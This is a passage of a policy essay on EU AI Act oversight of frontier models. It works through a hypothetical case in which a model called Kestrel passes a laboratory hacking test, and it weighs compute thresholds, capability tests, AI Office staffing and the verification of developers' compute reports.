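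A laboratory sets up a sealed copy of the backup system and gives Kestrel, its predecessor and a rival open model 60 attempts each. Kestrel succeeds 9 times, a rate of 15% with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%, and the other two models never succeed. The AI Office had decided in advance to seek a designation if a model's success rate was clearly above 5%, so Kestrel qualifies. The scientific panel sends a qualified alert on 16 April. After hearing from the company, the Commission designates Kestrel on 30 April for one year.

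The company now has the duties that come with systemic risk, but none of them affects the copies people have already downloaded. The AI Office therefore also has to send the details of the flaw to the maker of the backup system, and should do so as soon as the laboratory confirms them, without waiting for the designation.

One model doesn't trigger a change to the general rule. But in August, a second company's model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, passes the same test. The head of the AI Office now has two main options. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover both models but, on the assumptions behind the 2030 projection, would also cover about 35 others. The Commission could instead add the hacking test to its indicators of high-impact capabilities, which would affect only models that pass the test.

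Timing favours the second option. If the Commission adopts a delegated act at the end of October and nobody objects, it takes effect at the end of January 2028, nearly 11 months after the first report. By then, the compute needed to match Kestrel would have fallen to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP with a yearly efficiency gain of 3×, or 7 × 10^23 with 10×, so the lower threshold would already be too high. The hacking test would still work, though someone would have to run it on new models that no compute threshold had flagged to the AI Office.

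### Objections

Companies can reasonably object that it is hard to plan for a rule that may change every few months. A developer might start a training run below the threshold and finish above it because the regulator lowered the threshold during the run. The regulator can avoid most of this problem by applying a lower threshold only to training that starts at least three months after the change. Designation can't offer the same certainty, because it is meant for models that nobody expected to be dangerous. If the regulator published its triggers, developers would at least know what kind of result could lead to designation.

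The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing the Code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with immediate updates only in very rare cases. Two years is too long for a compute threshold, since the required compute could fall by a factor of 9 to 100 in that time, but combining scheduled reviews with a narrow emergency route is sensible.

Staffing is a harder problem. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If examining a model takes 10 staff-weeks and each person can spend 22 weeks a year on examinations, the unit can examine about 80 models a year. Under the slow-growth scenario, about 70 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2030, which the unit could just manage. Under the fast-growth scenario, about 480 would, and even a staff of 100 could examine only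 220.

The Code's drafters called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and for a separate foresight unit. They had found that staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that no one was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development. More staff would help, but the AI Office would still need a quick first check to clear most models without a full examination.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies the rules affect. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report. Meters built into the chips could give better evidence than cloud companies' billing records, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide enough use. Until then, a regulator should rely as much as possible on triggers that outsiders can check,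 such as tests of open models and reports from victims. It could also treat a developer's refusal to supply data as a reason to start testing.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, warns that regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, while regulating too late may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it works only if the disclosures contain what lawmakers need, and California's officials did not consider the year's most prominent break-in reportable.

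Acting early is safer when a measure is easy to undo. A regulator can easily stop testing a model or let a designation expire, but a company that has abandoned a product because of a mistaken rule may not regain its market. Because an open release can't be undone, a regulator should need less evidence to test a forthcoming open model than a closed one.
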